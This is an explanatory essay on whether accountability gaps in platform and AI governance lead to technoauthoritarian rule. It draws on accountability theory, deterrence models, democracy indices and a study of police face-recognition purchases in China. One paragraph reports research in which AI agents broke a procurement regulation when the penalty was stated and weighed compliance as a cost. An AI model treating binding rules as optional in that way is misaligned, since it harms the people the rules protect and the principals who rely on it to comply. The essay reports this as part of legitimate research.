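# Accountability gaps in platform and AI governance, and whether they lead to technoauthoritarian rule

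## What accountability means and where it can fail

Platform governance is the rules and practices by which companies and states run online platforms, which are services such as Facebook, X or TikTok that host other people's content or transactions and decide what users see. AI governance is the rules and practices that determine who may build, sell and use artificial intelligence, and on what terms. Critics in both fields complain of accountability gaps, meaning that companies and governments use data, algorithms and AI on people without having to answer for it. Many of these critics also argue that such gaps cause surveillance and covert political influence to spread and rule to become more authoritarian, in democracies as well as in dictatorships.

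Only evidence can show whether accountability gaps lead to technoauthoritarian rule, but the terms must be defined first. "Accountability" and "technoauthoritarianism" each have so many meanings that a careless choice of definition can determine the answer before anyone has examined a case.

### An actor and a forum

Accountability once meant that subjects reported to their rulers. In 1085 William I of England ordered property holders to report what they owned, and royal agents recorded it in the Domesday Books. Citizens now demand accounts from their rulers, and the word has acquired so many positive associations that Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He wanted a definition narrow enough to check whether a given European Union agency is accountable to anyone.

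On that definition, accountability is a relationship in which an actor, which may be an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into much the same steps and treats them as the usual ones. An accountability gap exists when information, questioning, judgment or consequences are missing or do not work.

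Scholars have argued over whether accountability requires consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a penalty distinguishes giving an account from volunteering information. The penalty can be informal, and a body other than the forum can impose it. In many countries, an ombudsman cannot fine anyone but may still secure redress, because parliament reads the ombudsman's reports and can pressure a minister.

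Public bodies usually face several forums at once. Bovens counts at least five kinds: political (voters, legislators, parties, the media), legal (courts), administrative (auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen), professional (peers and disciplinary tribunals) and social (interest groups, charities, clients). Bovens has doubts about the social forums because they often lack any power to judge or sanction. Those doubts matter for technology because outside researchers and campaign groups do much of the scrutiny in that field.

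Transparency, responsibility and legal liability are often mistaken for accountability. Even if a government publishes everything, there may be no forum that examines the information or is able to. Lechterman (2021) reports in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that when the discussion site Reddit released code showing how its content moderation algorithm worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on what the code meant. Responsibility ties a person to an act and its results, whether or not anyone can demand an explanation. People can also owe an account for something they did not do themselves, such as the conduct of a subordinate, a pet or a machine. Legal liability concerns who must pay compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people frequently confuse it with responsibility as a whole. In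 Bovens's scheme, liability is one consequence that one type of forum can impose, and a company may pay a large settlement without explaining what it did.

### A city buys cameras

For example, a city's police department might buy face-recognition cameras for the city's railway stations. The software compares each passing face with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts an officer when it finds a match. Here the police department is the actor and the elected city council is the forum, at least to begin with.

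The council first needs to know who is on the watchlist, how many alerts the cameras produce, and how many of those alerts are wrong. A gap can arise because nobody tells the council about the system, as when councillors learn of the purchase from a newspaper. It can also arise because the department never logged its false alerts and so can't report them, even if it is willing to.

A council that receives an annual report must also be able to question the people who can explain it. It can't do this if the police chief can decline to appear, or if only the vendor's engineers understand the software and the council cannot summon them. A symbolic safeguard is an oversight procedure that exists on paper but does not constrain the system it covers. For example, a police department may be required to file an impact assessment but file it a year after the cameras go live.

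Judgment can fail even when the figures are available. Say the cameras scan 100,000 innocent people a day and wrongly flag one in a thousand, and the software also correctly flags all five people on the watchlist who walk past. The vendor can truthfully advertise that its product clears 99.9 per cent of innocent passers-by, but of the 105 alerts the police receive each day, 100, or about 95 per cent, point at the wrong person. A council that has never decided which of these figures matters, or what level is acceptable, has no basis for judging the system.

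Accountability can also fail at the consequences stage. The council discovers that officers have used the cameras to identify people at a demonstration, and it unanimously condemns this use. But the contract runs for another five years without an exit clause, the department's budget stays the same, and nobody loses their post. Other forums may still step in. A wrongly arrested passenger can sue, a newspaper can print the names, and voters can remove the mayor. A gap between one actor and one forum therefore never proves that the actor answers to nobody, and anyone testing the causal claim has to look at the other forums too.

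Even if the city fixed all of this, so that the logs were complete, the engineers testified and the council could cancel the contract immediately, the council might review the filming of demonstrators and approve it. Lechterman argues that accountability checks whether conduct complies with some standard, and that no theory of accountability can supply the standard. Officials who faithfully carry out the orders of a genocidal regime are, in many respects, highly accountable. The political scientist Olsen, whom *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, instead counts formulating standards as part of accountability. Hearings do sometimes produce rules, which supports Olsen's view, but a hearing can as easily produce a bad rule as a good one. Lechterman concedes that people agree widely enough on basic human rights for forums to condemn gross abuses, though finer questions stay open.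 Too many standards can also do harm, because actors pick whichever burdens them least.

### Many hands

Several parties contributed to the wrongful arrest in the invented city. One company collected the photographs that trained the software, and another built the underlying model. The vendor adapted the model and chose how close a resemblance would count as a match. The police compiled the watchlist, and an officer on the platform made the arrest. Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. Bovens writes of organisations driven by traditions and decisions that cannot be traced to anyone.

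Machine learning makes the problem worse, as Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. Developers build on pre-trained models and toolkits from other firms, each of which is also the work of many people. Harm can begin with the choice of data, grow during the selection of a model and appear only in a use that the original developer never had in mind. It can also become unclear who is owed an explanation. If the software errs more often on one ethnic group, the explanation might be owed to the whole group, which bears the higher risk, or only to the passenger whom the police arrested. Cooper and colleagues also describe habits that help people escape accountability. Developers attribute errors to the statistical nature of the technology or blame the computer itself, and software companies use their terms of service to disclaim liability for products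 they own.

Someone may still be blamed, though not always whoever is responsible. A commentary on AIhub uses Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for the person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In the city, that person would probably be the officer on the platform.

A common excuse among people further up is that someone else would have done it. In *The Despots of Silicon Valley* (2024), an essay in The Atlantic, Adrienne LaFrance quotes Mark Zuckerberg giving a version of this excuse for having built Facebook. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that if the excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others in turn, and then no one is responsible for anything.

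To get round this problem, forums can treat the organisation itself as the actor, call its head to answer for everyone below, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens finds the last approach the fairest, but it is also the most laborious. Some forums choose not to assign blame, as when the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately named no culprits. One of its chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson would rather appoint named overseers in advance, with a duty to find and fix defects in how an organisation works, so that everyone knows whom to ask after the next failure.

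Cooper and colleagues think that engineers could trace harms through pre-trained models if they worked at it. Lechterman is less hopeful, arguing that better record-keeping would help in some cases but that in others nobody could separate the contributions. In the invented city, most of the difficulty looks avoidable, because someone could have recorded who chose the match threshold.

### Secrecy and the state's contractors

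Vendors often keep their methods secret to protect them from competitors. In 2016 a civil-society organisation revealed that American judges were using a biased algorithmic tool in sentencing. The judges did not understand its criteria, partly because the method was proprietary. As a result, the forum that is supposed to hear explanations from others could not have explained a tool it relied on.

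Governments exempt police and intelligence work from disclosure on grounds of national security. Some of this secrecy is justified, since suspects who can read a watchlist can avoid the places being watched. Lechterman, following the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, accepts that both trade secrets and national security can make transparency undesirable. But Bovens's definition requires an account only to a particular forum, and a judge or a legislative committee can read a secret file behind closed doors. The exemption becomes an accountability gap when it shuts out those forums too, or when the only people with clearance depend on the agency they oversee. Thompson saw that overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the knowledge tends to come from friends inside the agency.

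People also have little direct power over companies that work for the state. A firm that sells to the public loses money when customers leave, and a government loses office when voters turn against it. Passengers in the station can do neither to the camera vendor, because they don't buy from it and didn't elect it. Its customer is the police department, which may be happy with the product. Passengers can vote against the mayor, but the mayor can say that the software belongs to the vendor and its workings are confidential, while the vendor can say that the police decided how to use it.

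Each side may be right that it is accountable. Lechterman borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron between what an agent owes to whoever delegated a task and what a wrongdoer owes to those it has wronged. On Grant and Keohane's account, the World Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but very poorly accountable to the people its decisions affect. A vendor that sends the police monthly reports and pays a penalty for every hour of downtime is in the same position. In *Through a glass, darkly*, Hintz and Milan (2018) see data-based surveillance in Western democracies generally as a product of collaboration between state and industry, cut off from the mechanisms of accountability. This is not inevitable, since a city can insist on audit rights in the contract and a court can hear a suit against either party.

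### The word "technoauthoritarianism"

The older term, "digital authoritarianism", became prominent in the 2010s as political freedoms declined and states made more use of digital technology for repression, according to a research paper from the Khar Center. At first it described autocracies, and Pearson (2024) traces how its meaning widened in *Defining Digital Authoritarianism*. An influential 2019 definition by Polyakova and Meserole covered only authoritarian regimes that use digital technology to watch, repress and manipulate people, such as China's use of face recognition against the Uighurs. A year later, Yayboke and Brannen extended it to leaders with authoritarian tendencies. Steven Feldstein then defined "digital repression" by its purpose, deterring people from challenging the state, so that a democracy can practise it too.

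G'sell (2025), in *Digital Authoritarianism*, argues that dominant technology firms, like democratic governments, can adopt authoritarian tactics. LaFrance's essay instead describes an ideology among Silicon Valley's leaders that it calls "authoritarian technocracy", the belief that whatever can be built should be, and that the builders' power should have no limits. LaFrance finds forerunners in the Italian futurists and in the American technocrats who, after the First World War, wanted engineers to replace representative democracy. The essay relies largely on what executives and investors have said and written, which is better evidence of what they think than of how their companies affect a political system. LaFrance grants that the main dangers are not yet political in the traditional sense.

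*Digital authoritarianism* (Roberts and Oosterom, 2024), a literature review, lists "techno-authoritarianism" among several competing terms that writers often leave undefined. The most useful definition for judging whether accountability gaps lead to technoauthoritarian rule is the use of digital technology by states, companies or both to control people while escaping checks on power, whatever the formal type of regime.

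Pearson's proposal is broader. It would drop the requirement that anyone intends repression and count any digital technology that promotes authoritarianism, even by making people lonely. One example is the contact-tracing app that Norway launched during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have made people wary of being seen at a protest. But Norway switched the app off soon after Amnesty International published its criticisms, which looks more like accountability than a lack of it.

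The rival labels "surveillance capitalism" and "technofascism" describe a business model and an ideology, respectively. Under surveillance capitalism, a term the scholar Shoshana Zuboff made famous, companies collect data on behaviour in order to predict it and profit from it. Such a company could in principle answer to a strict regulator for everything it does. The model becomes relevant to authoritarian rule when states obtain the data, or when people who know they are being watched begin to censor themselves. Anton Shekhovtsov (2026), in *Worse than Fascism*, objects to the term "technofascism" and prefers "techno-oligarchy". Fascism glorifies a nation or race, needs permanent enemies and aims for an all-powerful state. The politics of the big technology companies, in Shekhovtsov's view, is radically individualist, treats oversight itself as the enemy, and hollows out the state while keeping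 its power to coerce. The objection is sound if that picture of the companies is even roughly right. The essay's title makes the stronger claim that this politics is worse than fascism, which rests on a forecast of where the companies' logic leads rather than a comparison of crimes so far.

*Taking off the blinkers* (Democratic Audit, 2018), by the political scientist Marlies Glasius, defines authoritarianism as, at its core, the sabotage of accountability: a pattern of actions that cuts people off from information about those who control them, or takes away their voice. Her companion article, *What authoritarianism is … and is not* (2018), explains that she defines it this way because political scientists had focused on elections and whole states, and so had little to say about authoritarian conduct by elected leaders. The definition works well as a description but causes trouble in a causal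 claim. If authoritarian practice is the sabotage of accountability, then the claim that accountability gaps lead to authoritarian rule is partly true by definition, and no evidence could count against that part. The phrase "escaping checks on power" carries the same risk. To test the claim, researchers have to measure the gap separately from its supposed effects. In the invented city, they would record the missing audit clause as the gap, then investigate whether the police start following demonstrators home.

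## The argument that weak accountability leads to technoauthoritarian rule, and its rivals

Writers who blame unaccountable technology for authoritarian rule seldom set out every step of their reasoning. Pieced together from several of them, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Companies and governments can gain money, votes or control by collecting data on people and steering what they see, and a well-informed forum would forbid some of the conduct that brings these gains.
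2. They do more of it when they do not expect to answer for it.
3. Such conduct makes people easier to control. The state may acquire capabilities that companies built, companies may exercise public power without public checks, or covert influence may weaken the voters and journalists who would otherwise impose checks.
4. Some of those who gain this power use it to control people and to escape courts, regulators, elections and reporters.
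5. Weaker forums permit more of the same conduct, so the process feeds itself.

Therefore weak accountability makes rule more technoauthoritarian than it would otherwise be.

The conclusion is a comparison, so it allows for other causes and for accountability gaps that don't lead to technoauthoritarian rule. Premise 4 is the easiest to doubt, because a city can own cameras that could track every demonstrator home and never use them for that.

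Stephan Lewandowsky (2026), a psychologist at the University of Bristol, makes a case of this kind in the Science editorial *Internet platforms must be held accountable for their actions*. He connects the worldwide retreat of democracy to political elites and to social media, which disproportionately amplify extremist content. He defends the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes platforms assess the risks they create, against the American government's charge of censorship. He also cites a British academic's record of more than 2,300 Trump administration actions that resemble authoritarian practice. The record doesn't show how many of these actions would have happened anyway if platforms had answered to a stricter regulator.

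### Three ways from a gap to political control

Companies track people to sell advertising, but a ruler who wants to know who attended a rally can use the same records. Deibert (2019), in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, called this commercial surveillance "a valuable proxy for authoritarian control". The state therefore does not have to build its own system. AI also cuts the cost and labour of watching a population, as Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) note in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a comparison of six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the trade in surveillance tools can sustain itself without anyone planning it. Governments pay for tools of control, and companies use the revenue and data to improve their products. The better products make new kinds of control possible, and some are then exported.

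Accountability is weak when nobody outside a government's contract with a technology company examines it, and by the time somebody does, the contract may be hard to undo. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, quotes the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company, who announced in 2021 that it aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". If Palantir achieved this, a legislature that wanted to cancel its contract would first have to replace many of the systems the government relies on.

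Companies can also exercise power without selling anything to the state. The largest set the norms of public communication and decide who gets access to jobs, credit and public services, largely without a democratic mandate, according to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026). Even a government with full legal authority over them may lack the technical skill to check what they do. *Platform Power, Free Speech, and Political Interference* (Radsch, von Thun and Lyn, 2025) adds that dominant platforms can manipulate or even censor particular people and groups because they choose what each user sees.

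Outside scrutiny of the platforms often depends on their consent. Facebook closed the accounts of researchers who were studying how misinformation spreads on the platform and how it targets users. The company said it was protecting privacy, but the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, quickly rejected that explanation. In *Technology and democracy*, Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev (2021) think Facebook was protecting the advantage of knowing a great deal about its users while they know little about it. The episode is good evidence that a company can block scrutiny it dislikes. It is weaker evidence of authoritarian rule, which would require the company to use its position to control people, not just to hide from researchers.

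Covert influence acts on the forums themselves. Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fractured Reality*, a report from the European Commission's research service, that citizens who lack good information struggle to hold governments to account. They think manipulators now often aim less to plant a particular false belief than to distract people and make them distrust everything.

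Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev give an example from Germany's 2021 election. The liberal party FDP showed Facebook users with "green" interests an advertisement that promised more climate protection through a legal limit on emissions, while frequent travellers saw one that promised to fight climate change without prohibitions or state intervention. Rivals and reporters cannot rebut an advertisement they never see, and voters cannot punish a contradiction if each of them has seen only one of the two advertisements. In this case the party was known, but an influence operation that works through fake accounts also hides who is speaking.

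It is uncertain how much this damages voters' judgment. After Britain's Supreme Court ruled in September 2019 that Boris Johnson had unlawfully suspended Parliament, public interest, measured by Google searches, fell by 93 per cent within five days. Johnson won an election by a landslide a few months later. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev connect this with shrinking attention spans online, where the most popular Twitter hashtags lasted 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. But interest in most news stories fades quickly, and many of Johnson's voters may have remembered the ruling and approved of the suspension. Scharfbillig and colleagues estimate that misinformation makes up about 1 to 10 per cent of the news and civic content people see online, and 10 to 30 per cent on contentious topics. They also concede that there is only limited evidence that generative AI has transformed recent elections.

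Each of these developments can make the others easier, which is the feedback loop in premise 5. A government that buys tools to read journalists' messages can find their sources, and then fewer sources talk. Voters learn less about the next purchase, so the minister who makes it takes less risk. A platform that helps the same government at election time has less to fear from its regulators.

The total loss of oversight in such a loop can level off. Suppose an initial loss of ten points on some scale leads to misconduct that weakens oversight by another five points. If each further loss is half the one before, the total approaches twenty points but never exceeds it. The loop can also run in reverse, as when a scandal leads a parliament to give an inspector new powers.

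### When misconduct pays

Premise 2 has an exact form in the economics of law enforcement. Bentham worked out the main idea in 1789, and economists largely neglected it until Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the standard version, which Polinsky and Shavell (2005) set out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, an offender weighs the gain from an act against the expected penalty. Write g for the gain, F for the penalty and p for the chance of having to pay it. Misconduct pays when

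g > pF.

Accountability can fail at any of three stages, so p is the product of three probabilities: that someone detects the misconduct, that a forum judges against the offender once the misconduct is detected, and that someone enforces the judgment once it is made.

Suppose a company can make $100 million by secretly selling its users' location histories. It has a 0.5 chance of getting caught and, if caught, a 0.4 chance of losing the case. If it loses, it has a 0.5 chance of paying the full penalty rather than escaping on appeal or settling for a token sum. The probability that it pays in full is then p = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so only a penalty above $1 billion would make the sale unprofitable on average. A $500 million fine would make headlines worldwide, but its expected cost is only $50 million.

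Doubling any one of the three chances halves the penalty required, to $500 million. If all three rise to 0.8, p is 0.512, and about $195 million is enough. If any of them is zero, no penalty works. Polinsky and Shavell also show that a fine deters too little when the offender's wealth is smaller than the fine the formula requires. A legal maximum below that fine has the same effect. With a maximum of $400 million, the law would deter this company only if p rose above 0.25.

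In the model, companies also have a motive to weaken forums. If the penalty is $1.2 billion, the expected cost is $120 million and the company stays honest. If it persuades politicians to cut the regulator's budget enough to halve the chance of enforcement, the expected cost falls to $60 million. Selling the data then leaves the company $40 million ahead on average, so it will spend up to that amount on lobbying.

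*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar inequality to India's data protection law and reaches a more optimistic result. It supposes that complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year. A company that does not comply risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a further 1 billion in lost reputation, with a 15 per cent chance that a breach occurs and the regulator punishes it. The expected loss is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying, and compliance would be worthwhile even if the chance were 3 per cent. The book concludes that the law's weak point is the regulator's capacity to detect breaches, since the fines are already large. This example and the location-data example reach different results because they use different illustrative figures. Only records of real investigations and payments can show which is closer to the truth.

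The model has several other weaknesses. Companies rarely know p, and they may be unable to value data that they might use to train a product years later. The chance of paying a penalty also depends on its size, because offenders facing a heavy fine try harder to hide and juries may hesitate to convict. The employee who made the decision may have collected a bonus and left before the company pays. Some companies break a law because they do not know what it requires, in which case advice may work better than a threat.

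Some people and organisations also obey the law because it is the law. Putting a price on a violation can weaken that motive. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports this effect in AI agents that had to buy supplies under an environmental regulation. Certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much as uncertified ones. Stating the penalty could lead agents to treat the obligation as a calculation, which favoured breaking it, although some models treated the regulation as binding however the researchers worded it. The finding may not apply to companies, but lawyers have a similar worry about them. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), whose text predates the EU's current data protection law, quotes the scholar Black: "when compliance becomes a matter of risk management, non-compliance becomes an option."

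The model fits governments worst. When a ministry loses a lawsuit, taxpayers pay, and the minister who ordered the surveillance may lose nothing. The gain is also often political rather than financial. A ruling party that reads its opponents' messages may win an election, and it is hard to say what fine would outweigh that. Officials respond mainly to votes and career prospects. A large judgment can still hurt them by taking money from other things voters want, but only if the press reports it and voters care.

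Governments can also lower p directly, since they classify files, set inspectors' budgets and, in many countries, appoint the prosecutors. Private lawsuits are a poor substitute. Polinsky and Shavell explain that lawsuits work best when victims know who harmed them, but people whom the police have secretly tracked usually don't know it. The threats that might restrain officials are dismissal, prosecution, electoral defeat and a court order ending the programme, and all of them require a forum that the government does not control.

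### Parties, elites and the order of events

Most scholars of democratic backsliding attribute it to parties and leaders and give technology a minor role. *Platforms, Politics, and the Crisis of Democracy* (Bennett and Livingston, 2025) reviews this work together with the separate literature on online misinformation. One of the main explanations, from Daniel Ziblatt, does not require the internet. Conservative parties tend to side with the rich, who have few votes, so when inequality grows these parties need to offer everyone else something other than economics. They rely on churches, single-issue groups and partisan broadcasters to rouse voters over religion, race or immigration. Sometimes these allies become more extreme and pull the party with them.

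Bennett and Livingston take a position in between. They criticise misinformation research for reducing politics to messages and brains while ignoring who holds power, but they think platforms matter as tools for organising. The political operative Roger Stone coined the slogan "Stop the Steal" before the 2016 American election, expecting Donald Trump to lose. In 2020 operatives and friendly media outlets revived the slogan, and it helped unite scattered extremist groups in a movement against the election result.

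The American left had the same platforms as the right, but only the right captured a party. Occupy Wall Street used the platforms to organise very large protests, and then its networks broke up into their separate parts. Bennett and Livingston attribute the difference to the right's narrower set of shared values and to the money, media and politicians that held its networks together. The different outcomes count heavily against any explanation based on technology alone.

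If parties and elites are the main cause, countries with the same platforms and equally weak rules should diverge depending on whether their parties shut extremists out, and stricter oversight of technology should make little difference. If weak accountability matters in its own right, countries with weaker oversight should move further toward authoritarian rule than others with similar parties and similar inequality.

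Democratic backsliding may also cause accountability gaps. A leader determined to stay in power might dismiss the auditor and pack the court before ordering spyware. Sania and colleagues accept that AI systems do not originate authoritarian practices, though they can extend them, make them cheaper and obscure who is responsible. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev cite a finding that the autocracies most committed to preventing an independent public sphere were also the most likely to introduce the internet. In those countries, at least, the wish to control people seems to have come before the internet did.

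Dates alone cannot show whether the accountability gap or the backsliding came first, because a leader may weaken oversight as the first step of a longer plan. The most useful cases are gaps that open by accident. A court might abolish a privacy regulator over a drafting error in the law that created it, or a budget crisis might halve the number of inspectors. If surveillance then spreads under a government that had shown no authoritarian leanings, backsliding cannot be the explanation. If it spreads only where leaders were already attacking the courts, the gap by itself has little effect. Researchers can use statistical studies to look for such accidents across many countries. Gaps and backsliding may also cause each other, and premise 5 requires backsliding to widen the gaps.

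### Exposure and state control

Digital media also help people expose abuse. *Digital Sovereigns Big Tech and Nation-State Influence* (2025) recounts how activists in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya used Facebook and Twitter during the Arab Spring to document events and contradict state news agencies. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev cite a comparison of 157 countries in which greater internet access was associated with less official corruption. This does not establish that the internet reduced corruption, since less corrupt governments may also build better networks. If it did, platforms with little accountability of their own were making governments more accountable.

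A video of police violence gives an accountability forum information, but somebody still has to judge and punish. The rival arguments can therefore be tested by looking at what happens after exposure in countries with free access to platforms and weak oversight of surveillance. If platforms protect people by themselves, officials there should often lose their posts or change course. If the main argument is right, the police should more often use the same platforms to find whoever filmed the video.

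Others see the main danger in state power over the platforms. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the US government pressed technology companies to remove apps and posts that hindered immigration enforcement. It also objects to European speech laws and the Digital Services Act, though whether the EU's rules amount to censorship is disputed. Proposals to remedy weak accountability with stronger regulation have to address the risk that an authority with the power to make platforms delete lies could also make them delete accurate reports.

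The American example supports both explanations. It is a case of state power over platforms, but it may also be an accountability gap, because pressure, unlike a formal order, may leave no decision for a court to review. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing whose posts platforms remove before and after a government gains authority over them. If state power is itself the danger, the government's critics should account for a growing share of removals even in countries with independent courts. If weak accountability is the danger, the abuse should be concentrated where no court or public record constrains the regulator.

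### Whether law can check economic power at all

Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, rejects the belief, shared by most of these explanations, that better law and stronger democracy could close the gaps. Part of the argument concerns autonomous AI. When companies copy books and music from the internet to train their models, they say this is lawful, copyright holders say it is illegal, and a court can decide. Veitch calls exploiting such uncertainty in pursuit of high returns "venture legalism". But the resulting systems are not legal persons and punishment cannot influence them, so Veitch holds that the distinction between legal and illegal does not apply to what they do, a condition Veitch calls "algorithmic a-legality".

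The other part of the case, which predates AI, is that law often authorises arbitrary power. Until the 1990s a husband in England could rape his wife without legal consequence, yet few people doubted that England was governed by law. Veitch argues that democracies likewise protect property so strongly that voters cannot control economic power, and that they are meant to work this way. Where the law permits the conduct, the F in the deterrence model is zero. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes military, defence and national security uses.

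The claim about autonomous systems is the weaker of the two. Veitch compares applying the law to them with reading a criminal statute to a horse. But courts don't need the horse to understand the law, because they can make its owner pay. An AI agent that moves between countries and has no identifiable owner would be harder to deal with, but the difficulty would be in detection and enforcement, which the main argument already covers.

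Veitch's claim about economic power is harder to answer. England changed its law on marital rape, but Veitch replies that a comparable change here would require giving up property rights and legal personality, on which the capitalist economy rests. That seems too strong, because legislatures have restricted what owners may do with factories and medicines without abolishing ownership. Similar restrictions may still be too small to matter against companies of this size.

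If Veitch is right, strict penalties and well-funded regulators should barely change how the richest companies behave. A forum that made a dominant company permanently give up a profitable practice would count against the strong form of the claim. Veitch also expects autonomous AI to make authoritarian states less secure, because they can neither imprison a machine nor win its loyalty. The main argument implies instead that digital control should help such states last. Regimes that relied heavily on AI and stayed stable for decades would therefore be evidence against Veitch, but a few quiet years would prove little because the forecast is long-term.

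## Statistical studies of technology, repression and political regimes

If weak accountability makes surveillance technology more dangerous, the same cameras should do more harm in a country with powerless courts than in one with strong courts. A researcher with data on many countries could test this by estimating

R = a + bT + cO + d(T × O).

Here R is the change in repression over some period, T is the amount of surveillance technology the government acquired, and O is the strength of oversight by courts, legislatures and the press, on a scale from 0 to 1. One more unit of technology changes repression by b + dO. If b is 4 and d is −3, that unit adds four points of repression where oversight is absent but only one point where it is at full strength. The argument that weak accountability leads to technoauthoritarian rule requires d to be negative.

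Few studies estimate d for surveillance technology with separate measures of courts, legislatures and the press. Most careful statistical work estimates something like b, much of it within China, where oversight is weak everywhere. The closest study to a full test compares mature democracies with all other regimes, and the economists who ran it do not claim to have found a cause.

### Cause, coincidence and the democracy indices

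In a hypothetical group of twenty countries, ten buy face-recognition systems for their police in the same year. Over the next five years, the buyers lose an average of six points on a 100-point democracy index, while the other ten lose one. Economists call the five-point gap between these changes a difference-in-differences estimate.

Those five points may have little to do with the cameras. The buyers' leaders may already have been dismantling democracy and bought cameras to help them do it (reverse causation). Or the price of the buyers' main export may have collapsed and set off protests, and the governments responded with both cameras and arrests, in which case the collapse is an omitted cause. Data from before the purchase help to separate these possibilities. If the buyers had also lost five points in the five years before the purchase, and the others one, the gap between their declines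 grew only from four points to five. The cameras could then account for about one point, and only if nothing else happened to the buyers in the year they bought them.

The index itself can be misleading because V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, builds much of its data from questionnaires that country experts fill in. An expert who reads about the new cameras might lower the country's civil liberties rating before the police have arrested anyone. The index would then fall after the purchase even if the government's conduct had not changed. Small changes in the score can also push a country over a threshold. Democracy Without Borders notes that V-Dem's previous annual report identified a "grey zone" of countries too close to the line between democracy and autocracy to classify with confidence.

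Glasius's definition of authoritarianism as the sabotage of accountability makes the causal claim partly circular, and these indices do the same by counting accountability as part of democracy. UTS's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026) explains that V-Dem's category of liberal democracy requires judicial and legislative constraints on the executive. If a government packs its courts, its score drops for that reason alone. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), for example, describes the most dramatic decline in American history and a dismantling of checks and balances, while elections remain largely unaffected for now. Much of that decline is therefore a loss of accountability. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, has the same problem. In its *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic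 Freedoms Have Been Hit* (2026), the indicators that fell furthest over two decades are media freedom, personal expression and due process, and the press and the courts are two of the main forums for accountability.

The global totals are still bleak. V-Dem now counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, according to WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026), a summary by a Norwegian free-expression forum. Seventy-four per cent of the world's people live under autocracy, partly because V-Dem classes India as one, and 7 per cent live in liberal democracies. Freedom of expression declined in 44 countries in 2025. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) counts 54 countries that became less free during the year and 35 that became freer. Vesteinsson (2026) reports in *Freedom on the Net 2026* that internet freedom has fallen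 for 16 years in a row.

Social media and cheap surveillance spread over the same period as the effects of a financial crisis and a pandemic. Researchers cannot separate these influences by looking at a single worldwide trend, so they need to compare places that acquired the technology at different times or for different reasons.

### Unrest and surveillance inside China

China has hundreds of prefectures, administrative areas below the province, under one national government. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used a global news database to identify 9,267 episodes of local protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They combined these with records of 28,023 contracts that Chinese security agencies, mainly police, had signed with face-recognition companies. They then compared each prefecture with itself over time and removed changes common to the whole country.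 When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of a set of figures, the number of contracts rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so the police seem to have reacted to unrest and not merely anticipated it.

A local boom or slump might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the team used the weather as a natural experiment, a change outside the researchers' control that can reveal cause and effect. A thunderstorm may keep people at home on a day when protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, but it gives the police no obvious separate reason to buy software. An algorithm selected the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather variables and their combinations. Using only the unrest that the weather predicted, the team got a larger estimate of about 0.38. But the method splits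 the data at random, and when the team repeated it with 100 different random starting points, the median estimate was 0.24, so the 0.38 figure is less certain than the direction of the effect.

It is harder to establish whether face recognition then reduces unrest, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble, and a naive comparison could make the software look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore measured how unrest in prefectures responded to weather that tends to bring people out. In a prefecture with an average stock of police face recognition, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation of stock cut that effect by about 0.23, or a quarter. The reduction was at least half where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, though cameras alone had no detectable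 effect.

The evidence for this second result is thinner. Two of the four main versions of the estimate are statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the other two only at the looser 10 per cent level. Although the weather is close to random, the stock of software is not, so a police force that invests in AI may also be better at breaking up protests in other ways. In the team's checks for such possibilities, face recognition bought by public hospitals, schools and banks did not significantly dampen unrest, and accounting for past police hiring left the result nearly unchanged. Censorship could hide some unrest from the news database, but the pattern held for protests, demands and threats alike, which censors presumably do not suppress equally.

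The purchases also helped the sellers. Companies that won their first security contract after a period of high unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and their likelihood of starting to export tripled. This supports the idea that money and data from repression can improve its tools. Beraja and colleagues caution that they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for its success in AI. The contracts they studied date from 2013 to 2019, and police can now buy far more capable software.

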